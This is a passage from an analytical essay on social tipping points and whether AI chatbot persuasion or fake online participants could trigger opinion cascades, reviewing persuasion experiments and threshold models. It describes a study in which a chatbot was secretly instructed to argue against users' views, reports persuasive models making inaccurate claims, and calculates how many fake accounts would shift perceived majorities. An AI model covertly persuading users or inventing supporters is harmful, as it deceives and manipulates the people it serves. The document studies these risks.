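A bigger problem is how Everall and colleagues measure the tipping point. They define it as the share of the population that has adopted when adoption is accelerating fastest. That share includes everyone who has adopted so far, so it isn't a critical mass. Most of the models started from a single adopter or from fewer than 5% of the population.

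An adoption curve can also have a moment of fastest acceleration when there is no tipping point at all. Suppose a habit spreads by simple contagion in a population where anyone can meet anyone. If F is the share who have adopted, the rate of adoption is kF(1−F), and the acceleration is

k²F(1−F)(1−2F)

Suppose the tipping point is defined as the point where adoption accelerates most. If F is the fraction of people who have adopted, a logistic curve reaches that point when 6F² − 6F + 1 = 0, or F = 21%. Yet one adopter is enough to start logistic growth, and the process doesn't change at 21%. The same method would report a tipping point of 16% even if nobody influenced anybody and adoption dates followed a bell curve. Results of around 20% to 25% are therefore partly what S-shaped curves in general would produce. Everall and colleagues say that their measure still needs a theoretical justification,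 and that neither a universal critical mass nor tipping itself is guaranteed.

They also mention a field study by Airoldi and Christakis in which some treatments greatly increased adoption once the researchers had targeted 20% to 30% of the population. This figure is closer to what a campaign planner needs to know because it is the share of people the intervention reached.

People also cite a much smaller figure, 0.3%, for changes in language. The review includes a study of such changes by Amato and colleagues, using records that span centuries. Everall and colleagues found very small critical masses in some models but not in the empirical studies, so their method evidently does not give 0.3% for these records. The two results need not conflict. Usage records show how many people had adopted a new form, but not how many would have kept using it whatever others did, so any figure for the committed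 minority has to come from a model or from an assumption about who those people were.

The choice of whom to count can also make the fraction almost arbitrarily small. If a language academy changes a spelling rule, schools and publishers then apply it to everyone. The academy's members are a tiny fraction of all speakers, but the change happens because of their authority and doesn't require a cascade. The 0.3% in the high-school simulations by Iacopini and colleagues is an unrelated figure.

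### What the 3.5% rule counts

According to an overview on the activist website Commons Library, Chenoweth's 3.5% figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them sought to overthrow a government or achieve territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goals within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The rule is that no campaign failed after 3.5% of the population had taken part in its peak event.

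Participation means the number of people at that one event, usually a mass demonstration, or the largest number of fighters in an armed campaign. It leaves out people who came only on other days and supporters who stayed at home. Chenoweth thinks this wider support was usually much larger, but nobody can measure it without opinion polls. If one supporter in ten turned out, a campaign that put 3.5% of the population on the streets had the support of 35%. At the same ratio, persuading 3.5% of the population would produce a crowd of 0.35%.

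The rule also counts a movement as successful when the government falls, even if the other 96.5% never march, whereas the minority in a tipping model succeeds when nearly everyone else adopts its behaviour. According to the Commons Library overview, a crowd of this size could bring down a government by disrupting the economy and politics, by showing and building wider sympathy, and by leading members of the elite to defect. A cascade may help to gather the crowd, but the 3.5% is then a result of that cascade, and we can't infer from it how few people could have started it.

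The 3.5% figure is also not a minimum. Chenoweth writes that most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached it. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, has wrongly described the rule on its website as the observation that most successful movements tended to mobilise at least this share.

Chenoweth's 3.5% rule is only a tendency. In Krugman's interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), Chenoweth gives two exceptions. In Bahrain, about 7% of the population mobilised between 2011 and 2014 (Chenoweth's earlier paper says over 6%), but the monarchy survived after Saudi Arabia sent troops. In Brunei in the 1960s, an armed rebellion of 4,000 people, about 4% of the population, failed too. Both countries are small monarchies with powerful allies, which may explain the failures.

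Few campaigns grow this large, so even a perfect record would not have shown that such campaigns always succeed. If 20 campaigns had passed 3.5% and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds that the data rely on accounts of very different movements, written at different times, in different languages and for different media. Crowd sizes are hard to estimate even for recent demonstrations.

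None of these campaigns was aiming for 3.5%, and Chenoweth has said that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately try to meet it. Chenoweth told Krugman that the campaigns reached 3.5% after years of building organisations, negotiating and winning over parts of the elite, and that the figure is "not a magic number". A movement that used online tools to fill the streets quickly might have the crowd without that preparation. Governments have also adapted. Nonviolent campaigns against autocracies succeeded more than 60% of the time in their best period but have done less well since the mid-2000s.

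### From paid name-matching to real norms

In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, Özden (2024) objects to using Centola's experiment as a guide to social change. Participants had no attachment to the names they gave strangers' faces, whereas eating meat or owning a car is part of people's traditions and ambitions. The experiment paid people to coordinate, but in real life the new behaviour often costs more, as electric cars and meat substitutes do. Participants also met one partner at a time, while people usually learn what is acceptable from families, groups of friends and the media. Özden finds it implausible that one round number should hold across different issues, cultures and periods, and mentions research that puts the tipping point for choosing reusable cups over disposable ones at 50% to 65%.

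The objection about payment is only partly right, because real conventions also reward coordination. A family that cuts its daughters may do so to make them marriageable, which is a far stronger incentive than 10 cents. But the naming experiment leaves out any difference in value between the two options. In the formula from the colour experiment, b is negative if the new behaviour is worse for the individual, and the tipping point is then above 50%. A loss equal to 30% of the maximum penalty gives 65%, the top of the range for cups. Özden's example therefore fits a threshold model quite well, but nobody should expect its tipping point to be 25%.

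Social norms sometimes change suddenly. In *Social Tipping Points*, Tavoni and Pizziol give the examples of support for same-sex marriage in the United States, the decline of smoking and the end of footbinding. They put the share of people needed to tip a norm at between 10% and 40%, depending on the situation, but add that researchers know little about what happens when committed minorities push in opposite directions, as they do on most political questions.

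A reader who replied to Özden pointed to experiments by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues that suggest how such a change could begin. In Saudi Arabia, they told men what other men really thought about women working outside the home. By the reader's account, this raised the share who accepted help finding work for their wives by 9 percentage points, or 36%. In a US experiment, the share of people willing to donate publicly to an anti-immigration group rose from 20% to 33% when they learned that Trump had won the county in question. Neither experiment used a committed minority, but both changed what people believed about others, as the poll in the colour experiment did. The behaviour also mattered to the people involved.

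These results are evidence against the claim that social influence works only on trivial choices. They show how people responded to information from the researchers, but they are not evidence of a cascade, which would require those people's actions to influence others in turn. Few neighbours would even see someone accept help from an employment service.

The same reader noted that laws change when support passes a fixed number of votes. Opinion can therefore rise slowly for decades and still produce a sudden run of legal victories, which people may then take as a sign that views have shifted. Some of the abrupt changes that Özden's opponents cite could have happened this way, without a critical mass in the population.

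Each fraction below measures something different, so it would be a mistake to average them or compare any of them directly with the share of people a campaign has persuaded.

| Setting | What was counted | Fraction | Was the minority committed? | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game simulation (Xie and colleagues) | Agents who never switch | 9.8% | Yes | Failed matches only |
| Naming experiment (Centola and colleagues) | Confederates | Failed at 21%, succeeded at 25% | Yes, by instruction | 10 cents per mismatch |
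| Colour choice (Andreoni and colleagues) | Everyone who has switched so far | Most groups passed 23% or 30%; none passed 43% without help | No | A penalty, heaviest for the first to move |
| Partisan labels (Ehret and colleagues) | People with a payoff for switching | 50% was enough with neutral labels and failed with political ones | No, they could refuse | Mismatches, plus disloyalty to one's party |
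| Review of network studies (Everall and colleagues) | Adopters when adoption accelerates fastest | Averages of 24% and 27%; range 10% to 43% | Mostly unknown | Varied |
| Reusable cups (Özden) | People choosing reusable cups | 50% to 65% | Not stated | Inconvenience |
| Campaigns against governments (Chenoweth) | People at the largest event | 3.5%, with at least two exceptions | Unknown | Time, and often a risk of violence |
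| Language change | People presumed to have started it | 0.3% | Assumed, not observed | Usually small |

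## How many people AI conversations change, and for how long

Comparing any of these fractions with an AI campaign requires an estimate of the persuaded share, which is a product of four factors:

persuaded share = reach × engagement × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of the population that hears from the campaign, for example through an advert inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Engagement is the share of those people who then have a conversation in which the chatbot argues the campaign's case. Effect is the change one such conversation produces, and persistence is the fraction of that change left on the day that matters. Because these factors multiply, one small factor makes the product small. A campaign that reaches everybody, engages 1% of them, moves support by 20 points and keeps 40% of the gain changes 0.08% of the population.

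Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, complain that almost all research had measured only the effect of AI conversations on people whom an experimenter had recruited to take part. Most of the evidence is still of this kind.

### The effect of one conversation

The largest set of measurements is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a language model that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Across 19 models, 707 issues and nearly 77,000 responses, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, relative to a control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved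 15.2 points. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the estimates were 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who had disagreed.

The models were most persuasive when they were told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so a campaign would gain little from collecting personal data for this purpose. But in the most persuasive conditions, 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

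In the first two studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI had a persuasive effect of 13.9 points. The effect was 8.3 points for champion debaters, who had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, and 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver in a conversation.

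Views on candidates appear harder to move than views on policies. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which 2,306 US citizens talked with a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured its candidate and had a larger effect on those who did not. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. All participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

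An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale doesn't necessarily mean that 10% of people changed sides. One person in ten might have moved from 0 to 100, or everyone might have moved by 10 points, in which case only those who began just below the midpoint crossed it. Threshold models are based on how many people now act differently, so using them requires the number who changed sides.

Two results come closer to that number. In the comparison with experts, 48% of the people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, so 48% is too high an estimate of the AI's effect. In their field experiment, Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski counted answers about a basic income of $1,500 a month as votes for or against it. They found that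 one openly persuasive conversation moved a net 21% of votes to the side the chatbot argued for, which could mean that 25% moved towards that side and 4% moved away.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures are already shares of people, so they can go into the product without conversion.

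The two experiments also varied the model and the way it argued, and there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these correlations are very uncertain, and the second is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

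The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7. So it would be risky to choose a campaign's methods, or judge its danger, from attitude experiments alone.

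An exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes differ. The effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came largely from mobilising people who already supported it.

The comparison with professional canvassers also measured an action, since participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. Larger gifts matter for fundraising, but a threshold model counts only whether each person gives.

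The experiments show that AI can get people to act as well as agree, but the actions were signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus, which are easy and which friends and neighbours rarely see. The experiments don't show whether AI could get people to take harder, more visible actions that count toward other people's thresholds, such as joining a strike.

### Getting people into the conversation

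All these experiments paid participants to talk to the AI. To find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, Kalla's team built one with the features of a commercial assistant and emailed 4.97 million registered voters an invitation to use it. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Joining a study that lasts for months is a lot to ask, so this rate doesn't indicate how many people would use a popular chatbot, but it does show that unsolicited invitations recruit few people.

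After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this only where the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The researchers chose this subject partly because it connects with everyday conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the chatbot, and by the end 60% of the group had encountered the subject. The rest never did, although the study paid people for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

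Eight weeks of this covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Measured in votes, the covert effect was 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and open conversations. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

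An operator could make the chatbot more forceful, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Chatbots also have few opportunities to persuade voters in ordinary use. Kalla's team cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of users who raise the subject at some point must be higher, because most people have many conversations.

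Suppose half of a population used a chatbot with a secret instruction like the one in the experiment. At the estimated effect of 1 percentage point among users, eight weeks of covert persuasion would change 0.5% of the population. At the top of the margin of error, it would change just under 2%.

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to advertise to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the same advert, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 points, Chen and colleagues estimate a gain of 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the 130 million.

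### What a persuaded voter costs

The 5 points come from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that their state charges residents. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. A conversation cost $3.68 through an unpaid invitation on Meta and $2.39 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. That gives $74 and $48 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for online video adverts.

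This comparison depends heavily on an assumption about the adverts. People pay less attention to adverts outside an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect. On that assumption, an advert has a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points and, at $50 per 1,000 viewers, costs $100 per persuaded voter. If 14% of the effect remains, the cost falls to about $7, and the chatbot is by far the more expensive method. A $2.39 conversation would need a lasting effect of more than 30 percentage points to match that cost.

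Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign adverts, which earlier models had only matched. A larger effect would lower the cost of persuading each voter, but it would do little about the shortage of people willing to talk to a chatbot.

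That shortage may be a tighter limit than money. Persuading 3.7% of about 260 million American adults at $48 to $74 each would cost between $460 million and $710 million, which a government or a very rich campaign could afford. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

### How quickly the effect fades

Several studies went back to their participants later.

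| What the conversation was about | Time since | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | About 9 points | About 3 to 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| College fees for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 13 points | 5 points | About 38% |
| Social media and mental health (Kalla) | 3 weeks | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 | About 58% |
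| The same | 9 weeks | 0.17 | 0.03, possibly chance | About 16% |
| UK policies, in the comparison with experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Donations to charity, in the same comparison | 4.5 months | 15 pence more than canvassers raised | No detectable effect | Unknown |

The rows on social media come from a pilot that Kalla's team ran before their main experiment, and the two measured different things. For nine days, some users' chatbots emphasised the benefits of social media for mental health while others gave a balanced account, and the researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject. The team had also planned to survey people again four weeks after the open conversation about basic income, but cancelled that survey because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows, therefore, how long the 21-point effect lasted.

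The share of the effect that remains also depends on the measure. In the experiment on college fees, 38% remained when Chen and colleagues counted people who supported the policy, and 57% remained on a scale that averaged three related questions. Some people had evidently gone back from support to neutrality but still viewed the policy more favourably than before.

If 36% to 42% of an effect remains after a month, it has halved roughly every three weeks. At that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but 14% remained in the comparison with experts. The most likely explanation is that most of the change fades within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and issues.

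The fast part of the fading matters most for a cascade. In the naming game described earlier, a shrinking committed minority that began at 12% succeeded only if its half-life was longer than roughly 100 rounds of conversation. If the half-life were three weeks, people would have to discuss the subject nearly five times a day to fit in that many rounds. The participants in the AI conversations had gone back to their ordinary lives before the follow-up, so the fading may reflect pressure from friends who disagreed as well as forgetting. Premise 2 of the cascade argument depends on how much each contributes, but no study separates them.

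### Whether persuaded people persuade others

None of these experiments followed the participants' friends or colleagues. No other study appears to have measured whether people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others. This is a large gap, because a cascade spreads through people who were themselves persuaded.

The closest experiment is in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025). Participants had a three-way text conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade them and a second AI that was supposedly being persuaded alongside them. They changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded, and less when it resisted. This suggests that seeing someone else be persuaded is itself persuasive. But the experiment tested only whether AIs influenced people, not whether those people then influenced others.

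Let k be the average number of further people each persuaded person persuades. As with the amplification factor, the final total is the original number multiplied by 1/(1−k), so a chain needs a k of about 1 to keep itself going. If the effect halves every three weeks, people stay persuaded for about 30 days on average, long enough for four weekly conversations on the subject. By this rough calculation, each person would have to convert one listener in four for k to reach 1.

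In the comparison with experts, ordinary people paid to persuade strangers moved them by 4.7 points. If that meant converting 4.7% of listeners, k would be about 0.2 and the total would rise by roughly a quarter. Friends may be more persuasive than strangers, but someone who has changed their mind a little rarely tries to convert everyone they meet, and their friends will often argue back. The estimate also assumes that persuasion is a simple contagion. If it is a complex one, a few scattered converts would persuade even fewer people.

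### What a conversation with one person in twenty adds up to

Suppose a campaign manages to get 5% of a population into an open conversation as effective as the one about basic income. In the United States that would be about 13 million adults, more than ten times as many as Chen and colleagues' advert would attract from half the country's adults. Reach times engagement is 5%, the effect is 21 points, and the immediate change is

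0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points

or about 1% of the population. If the effect fades as in the other studies, about 0.4% would still be changed after a month and 0.15% after ten months.

If the campaign repeated the conversations every month and 40% of each month's total carried over to the next, the persuaded share would level off at 1.05/(1−0.4), or about 1.8%. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first one. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues say this still needs testing.

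One per cent is below almost every critical mass in the earlier sections, from 3.7% in the most easily tipped of the three example populations to about 25% in Centola's experiment. With an effect of 21 percentage points per conversation, reaching 3.7% would take conversations with about 18% of the population, and reaching the naming game's 9.8% would take 47%. One conversation with everyone would not be enough to reach 25%. The exception is the 0.3% from the high-school simulations, but it holds only in a model whose key parameter nobody has measured.

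Even these comparisons favour the campaign too much, because they assume that everyone it persuades becomes committed. Under that assumption, participation in the example population with a mean threshold of 25% would rise from 0.8% to 2.2% and stop there. If those people were persuaded but not committed, the campaign would need conversations with about two thirds of the population to get past the tipping point of 14.4%.

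A campaign could still start a cascade in a population that was already close to tipping. If 3% were committed before the campaign began, another 1% would be enough, provided that they stayed committed too. So the product alone can't rule out a cascade, but it does show that the population would have to be very close to tipping already. A campaign planner would have no reliable way to tell whether it was.

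### Mobilising supporters and converting opponents

The calculation so far treats everyone a campaign changes as equivalent, but the campaign's effect depends heavily on whether they already agreed. In the lecture hall from the first section, nearly all the students already want to leave at five, so a chatbot that convinced the remaining few that the lecture was too long would barely affect how many left. If it instead prompted fifteen hesitant students who already wanted to leave to walk out, everyone else would see more people leaving.

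In the model, mobilising a supporter raises participation at once. Converting an opponent usually only lowers that person's threshold, often with no immediate effect. Someone who would never have left the hall might now leave once 70% of the people in it have gone, but that makes no difference while only 2% are leaving. The lower threshold matters if a cascade starts for some other reason, because fewer people then hold out and the cascade can end with more people leaving.

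The petition experiments suggest that AI changes non-supporters' opinions more than supporters', but is more likely to get supporters to act. So the larger attitude effects among opponents, such as the 26-point effect in the *Science* study, are probably a poor guide to how many new participants a campaign would gain.

Mobilisation is less efficient if it mainly reaches the most willing people, because Efferson and colleagues found that getting them to commit brings in the fewest others. In the same population with a mean threshold of 25%, mobilising the next most willing 1% of people would bring in nobody else, while mobilising a random 1% would bring in about one more person for every three mobilised.

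How serious this is depends on why the supporters had not acted. If AI conversations persuaded supporters with high thresholds to act, the conversations would add participants whom the early stages of a cascade would not have recruited. The petition experiments recorded how much people supported each cause but not how many others they wanted to see sign first, so the results can't show whether the people who responded had high thresholds.

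Persistence, the last factor in the product, also depends on when people act. It is effectively 1 for a petition, because a signature stays even if the signer loses interest the next day, and for a vote if the conversation takes place just before the election. If 5% of a population had a conversation that raised signing by 19.7 points, about an additional 1% of the population would sign. A strike or a new custom needs people to keep taking part week after week. The only follow-up of an action so far, the one on donations, found no detectable effect after four and a half months.

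## How fake participants change what people think the majority believes

In the previous section's example, a campaign that persuaded people one conversation at a time changed only about 1% of the population. A campaign that invents supporters doesn't have to change anyone's mind at first, because people act on the share of adopters they perceive. In the lecture hall from the first section, the thirty invented accounts would take the apparent number of leavers past the tipping point of twenty. Students who believed those accounts might then leave too, which would increase the real number of leavers.

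Fake participants would probably fail to mislead people about the majority view in a lecture hall, where anyone can look around and count. They are more likely to succeed when people can judge what others think only from their posts, as when estimating how many voters in another region support a policy.

### Counting posts instead of people

Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposal online, each posts once, and 100 of them (10%) are in favour. If 100 fake supporters also post once each, 200 of the 1,100 posts are in favour, or 18%. If the fake supporters post five times each, 600 of the 1,500 posts are in favour, or 40%.

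In the earlier example population, which has a mean threshold of 40%, raising the perceived share from 18% to 40% increases the proportion of people whose thresholds are met from less than 2% to half.

Fake participants have more effect if most real people read without posting. If only 100 of the 1,000 people post, and ten of them are in favour, then 100 fake participants who each post once in favour raise the share of supporters among those posting from 10% to 55%.

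To find how many fakes would start a cascade, let q be their share of all posts and r the share of real people who have adopted the behaviour. If real people post equally often whatever they think, the visible share is

v = q + (1−q)r

In the next round, everyone whose threshold is at or below v joins, so r becomes F(v). At a resting point,

v = q + (1−q)F(v)

This is the equation for a committed minority, with q in place of c. In this model, a fake account has the same effect on other people as a committed person who posts equally often, so the critical values from the threshold section also apply here.

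| Mean threshold | Share of posts that must be fake | Fakes per 1,000 real people, posting equally often | Fakes per 1,000, posting five times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% | 39 | 8 |
| 40% | 19.6% | 244 | 49 |
| 50% | 30.4% | 437 | 87 |

These numbers hold only if everyone sees every post, believes it is real and doesn't notice who wrote it. The numbers in the last column are probably too low, since the Twitter-bot experiment described earlier suggests that one account posting five times has less effect than five accounts posting once.

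How far fake participants shift the visible share of support also depends on the size of the discussion. A thousand fakes among a million people who each post once would raise that share from 10% to only 10.1%. But five fakes in a thread with 20 real commenters, two of them in favour, would raise it from 10% to 28%. A campaign with limited resources would therefore distort small conversations much more than a national debate. Its effect on what people think the majority believes would depend on whether the people in those conversations took them as typical of the country.

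### Three reasons to go along with a crowd

Social scientists have described three mechanisms that lead people to follow an apparent majority. The arithmetic doesn't cover these mechanisms, which differ in what the person privately thinks and in what happens once the fake participants are exposed.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. For example, a student might want to leave a lecture but tell the others that it's fascinating. When many people do this, each of them sees a majority that doesn't exist, and that apparent majority can collapse quickly once a few people speak honestly. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

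Fake supporters of the existing order can add to the pressure on others to pretend they support it, while fake dissenters can reduce that pressure. Fake dissenters should be most effective where a majority already agrees with them privately. In that case, the false impression they create is closer to people's real opinions than their public behaviour was.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the *spiral of silence*, a theory in which people who sense they are in the minority tend to keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look even weaker, so others on that side fall silent too, without anyone having to lie or change their mind.

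Suppose 600 of 1,000 people support a plan, 400 oppose it, and everyone speaks. Adding 300 fake opponents makes the supporters look like a 46% minority. If 250 supporters then fall silent, the 400 real opponents outnumber the 350 supporters still speaking. Removing the fake opponents at that point leaves visible support at 47%, so supporters still look like a minority.

*To Tweet or Not to Tweet* (2020) reports an experiment on the first step of such a spiral, in which researchers covertly altered a Twitter debate about vaccines so that most people seemed to disagree with the participant. This led some participants to stay silent, although those with "hard core" attitudes tended to speak up anyway. The experiment did not test whether one person's silence led others to stay silent. People may also rely on more than online posts when deciding whether to speak. In the simulation in *Bringing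 Reference Groups Back* (2014), a person's willingness to speak depends on both the media and the opinions of those nearby, so a fake crowd might have to outweigh real friends and colleagues.

The third mechanism, the *information cascade*, can happen without social pressure. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can ignore what they know because they learn from what others do. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each customer has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Customers decide one after another whether to buy it, and they can see earlier choices but not the impressions behind them.

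1. The first customer has a good impression and buys.
2. The second also has a good impression and buys.
3. The third has a bad impression, but the two purchases outweigh it, so the third customer buys too.
4. Every later customer is in the same position and buys, whatever their own impression.

After the first two purchases, the chance that the product is good is 49/58, or 84%. It is still 84% after a thousand more, because later customers would have bought regardless of their own information, so their purchases add no evidence. This makes information cascades fragile. If people learn that the first two buyers were fakes, the chance falls back to 50%, even though a thousand real purchases followed.

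| Mechanism | What the person privately thinks | What others see | If people learn that the voices were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | Disagrees with the apparent majority | Agreement | The pressure eases, unless real people are now enforcing the view |
| Spiral of silence | Disagrees with the apparent majority | Nothing | Some may speak again, but the silence of others still misleads them |
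| Information cascade | Believes the apparent majority is probably right | Agreement | The reason for agreeing disappears |

A threshold cascade can be much harder to break, because enough real participants can keep it going without the false impression that started it. Exposing a campaign should therefore help most with factual claims and product ratings, and least with behaviour that is safe only when many people do it, at least if the exposure comes after the cascade.

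### When people expect fakes

People may know that some participants are fake without knowing which ones. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, add this possibility to the 1992 model. Each participant is fake with probability ε and then appears to buy whatever the product's quality. Everyone knows ε and discounts purchases accordingly. If private impressions are right with probability p, a purchase counts for

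η = log[(p + (1−p)ε) / (1 − p(1−ε))] / log[p / (1−p)]

times as much as a refusal, which can only come from a real person. When p is 70%, this weight is 0.80 if 10% of participants are fake and 0.32 if half are.

The table gives the chance that a bad product sets off a cascade of buying. The middle column applies the original rule, under which people assume every purchase is real and a two-purchase lead starts a cascade. The last column uses Poojary and Berry's equations.

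| Share of participants who are fake | Nobody suspects | Everyone knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 22.0% |
| 30% | 52.0% | 34.9% |
| 32% | 54.8% | 22.0% |

When people expect fakes, having very few of them is worse for the manipulator than having none. Without fakes, one purchase and one refusal cancel out. With 1% fakes, the purchase counts for slightly less, so the next customers lean a little against buying, and one more refusal is enough to start a cascade of refusals. The manipulator does better than with no fakes only once they exceed about 2% of participants. The chance of a buying cascade drops suddenly again at 31%, where a purchase starts to count for less than half as much as a refusal and starting a buying cascade from an even position takes three purchases in a row instead of two.

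Real readers don't know the exact share of fakes or calculate like this, but the model gives a reason to doubt that more fake voices always produce more influence. Its last two rows suggest how much suspicion could help, though suspicion also makes good products less likely to catch on.

### A few per cent of bots in a simulation

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated a spiral of silence on a social network in *Are social bots a real threat?* In a highly polarised population, bots making up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, a much smaller figure than most of those in the threshold table. The result depended on the bots' position in the network and how densely connected it was. Among the simulated people, the best-connected one determined the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time.

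The polarised starting point explains much of this, because an evenly split population is about as easy to tip as a population can be. Bots that make up 4% of the network and post as often as everyone else raise their side's visible share only from 50% to 52%, so most of the final change must come from simulated people who fall silent in response. Without bots, each side would win half the time by symmetry, so winning two times out of three would be an improvement of 17 percentage points. If the bots' side started at 10%, the same share of bots would raise its visible support only to 13.6%, and its supporters would still see themselves as a small minority.

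The simulation is therefore evidence that a few bots could determine which of two evenly matched camps appears to be winning, but not that they could make a fringe view dominant. It also measures the opinion climate, meaning what people hear others say, so the other camp could still win a secret ballot.

Keijzer and Mäs, in *The strength of weak bots*, use a different simulation to explain why bots' messages can spread quickly even though bots have little direct contact with human users. According to the summary in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), a bot that influences people weakly and slowly avoids alienating its followers and their friends, so its message can travel further. Having little contact with bots might therefore not protect people from their influence. But both simulations' results come from rules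 that the modellers chose, so experiments with real people are needed to show whether an artificial participant counts toward anyone's threshold.

### Whether people go along with artificial voices

Sasaki's experiment, mentioned in the previous section, tested this with one extra AI. An AI urged 480 people in Japan to eat more regularly or healthily, and a second AI, called Yuu, either agreed halfway through, never agreed or was absent. Some participants first chatted with Yuu about everyday habits.

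Participants' own acceptance of the argument rose sharply at the moment Yuu agreed. After the initial chat, attitudes moved 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu agreed than when Yuu did not. However, the group that saw Yuu agree did not differ significantly from people who had talked to the persuader alone. The group that saw Yuu remain unconvinced moved 0.36 points less than people who had talked to the persuader alone, a significant difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an artificial participant's doubt weakens persuasion than that its agreement strengthens it. Among people who saw Yuu agree, those who had chatted with it first moved 0.43 points more than those who had not.

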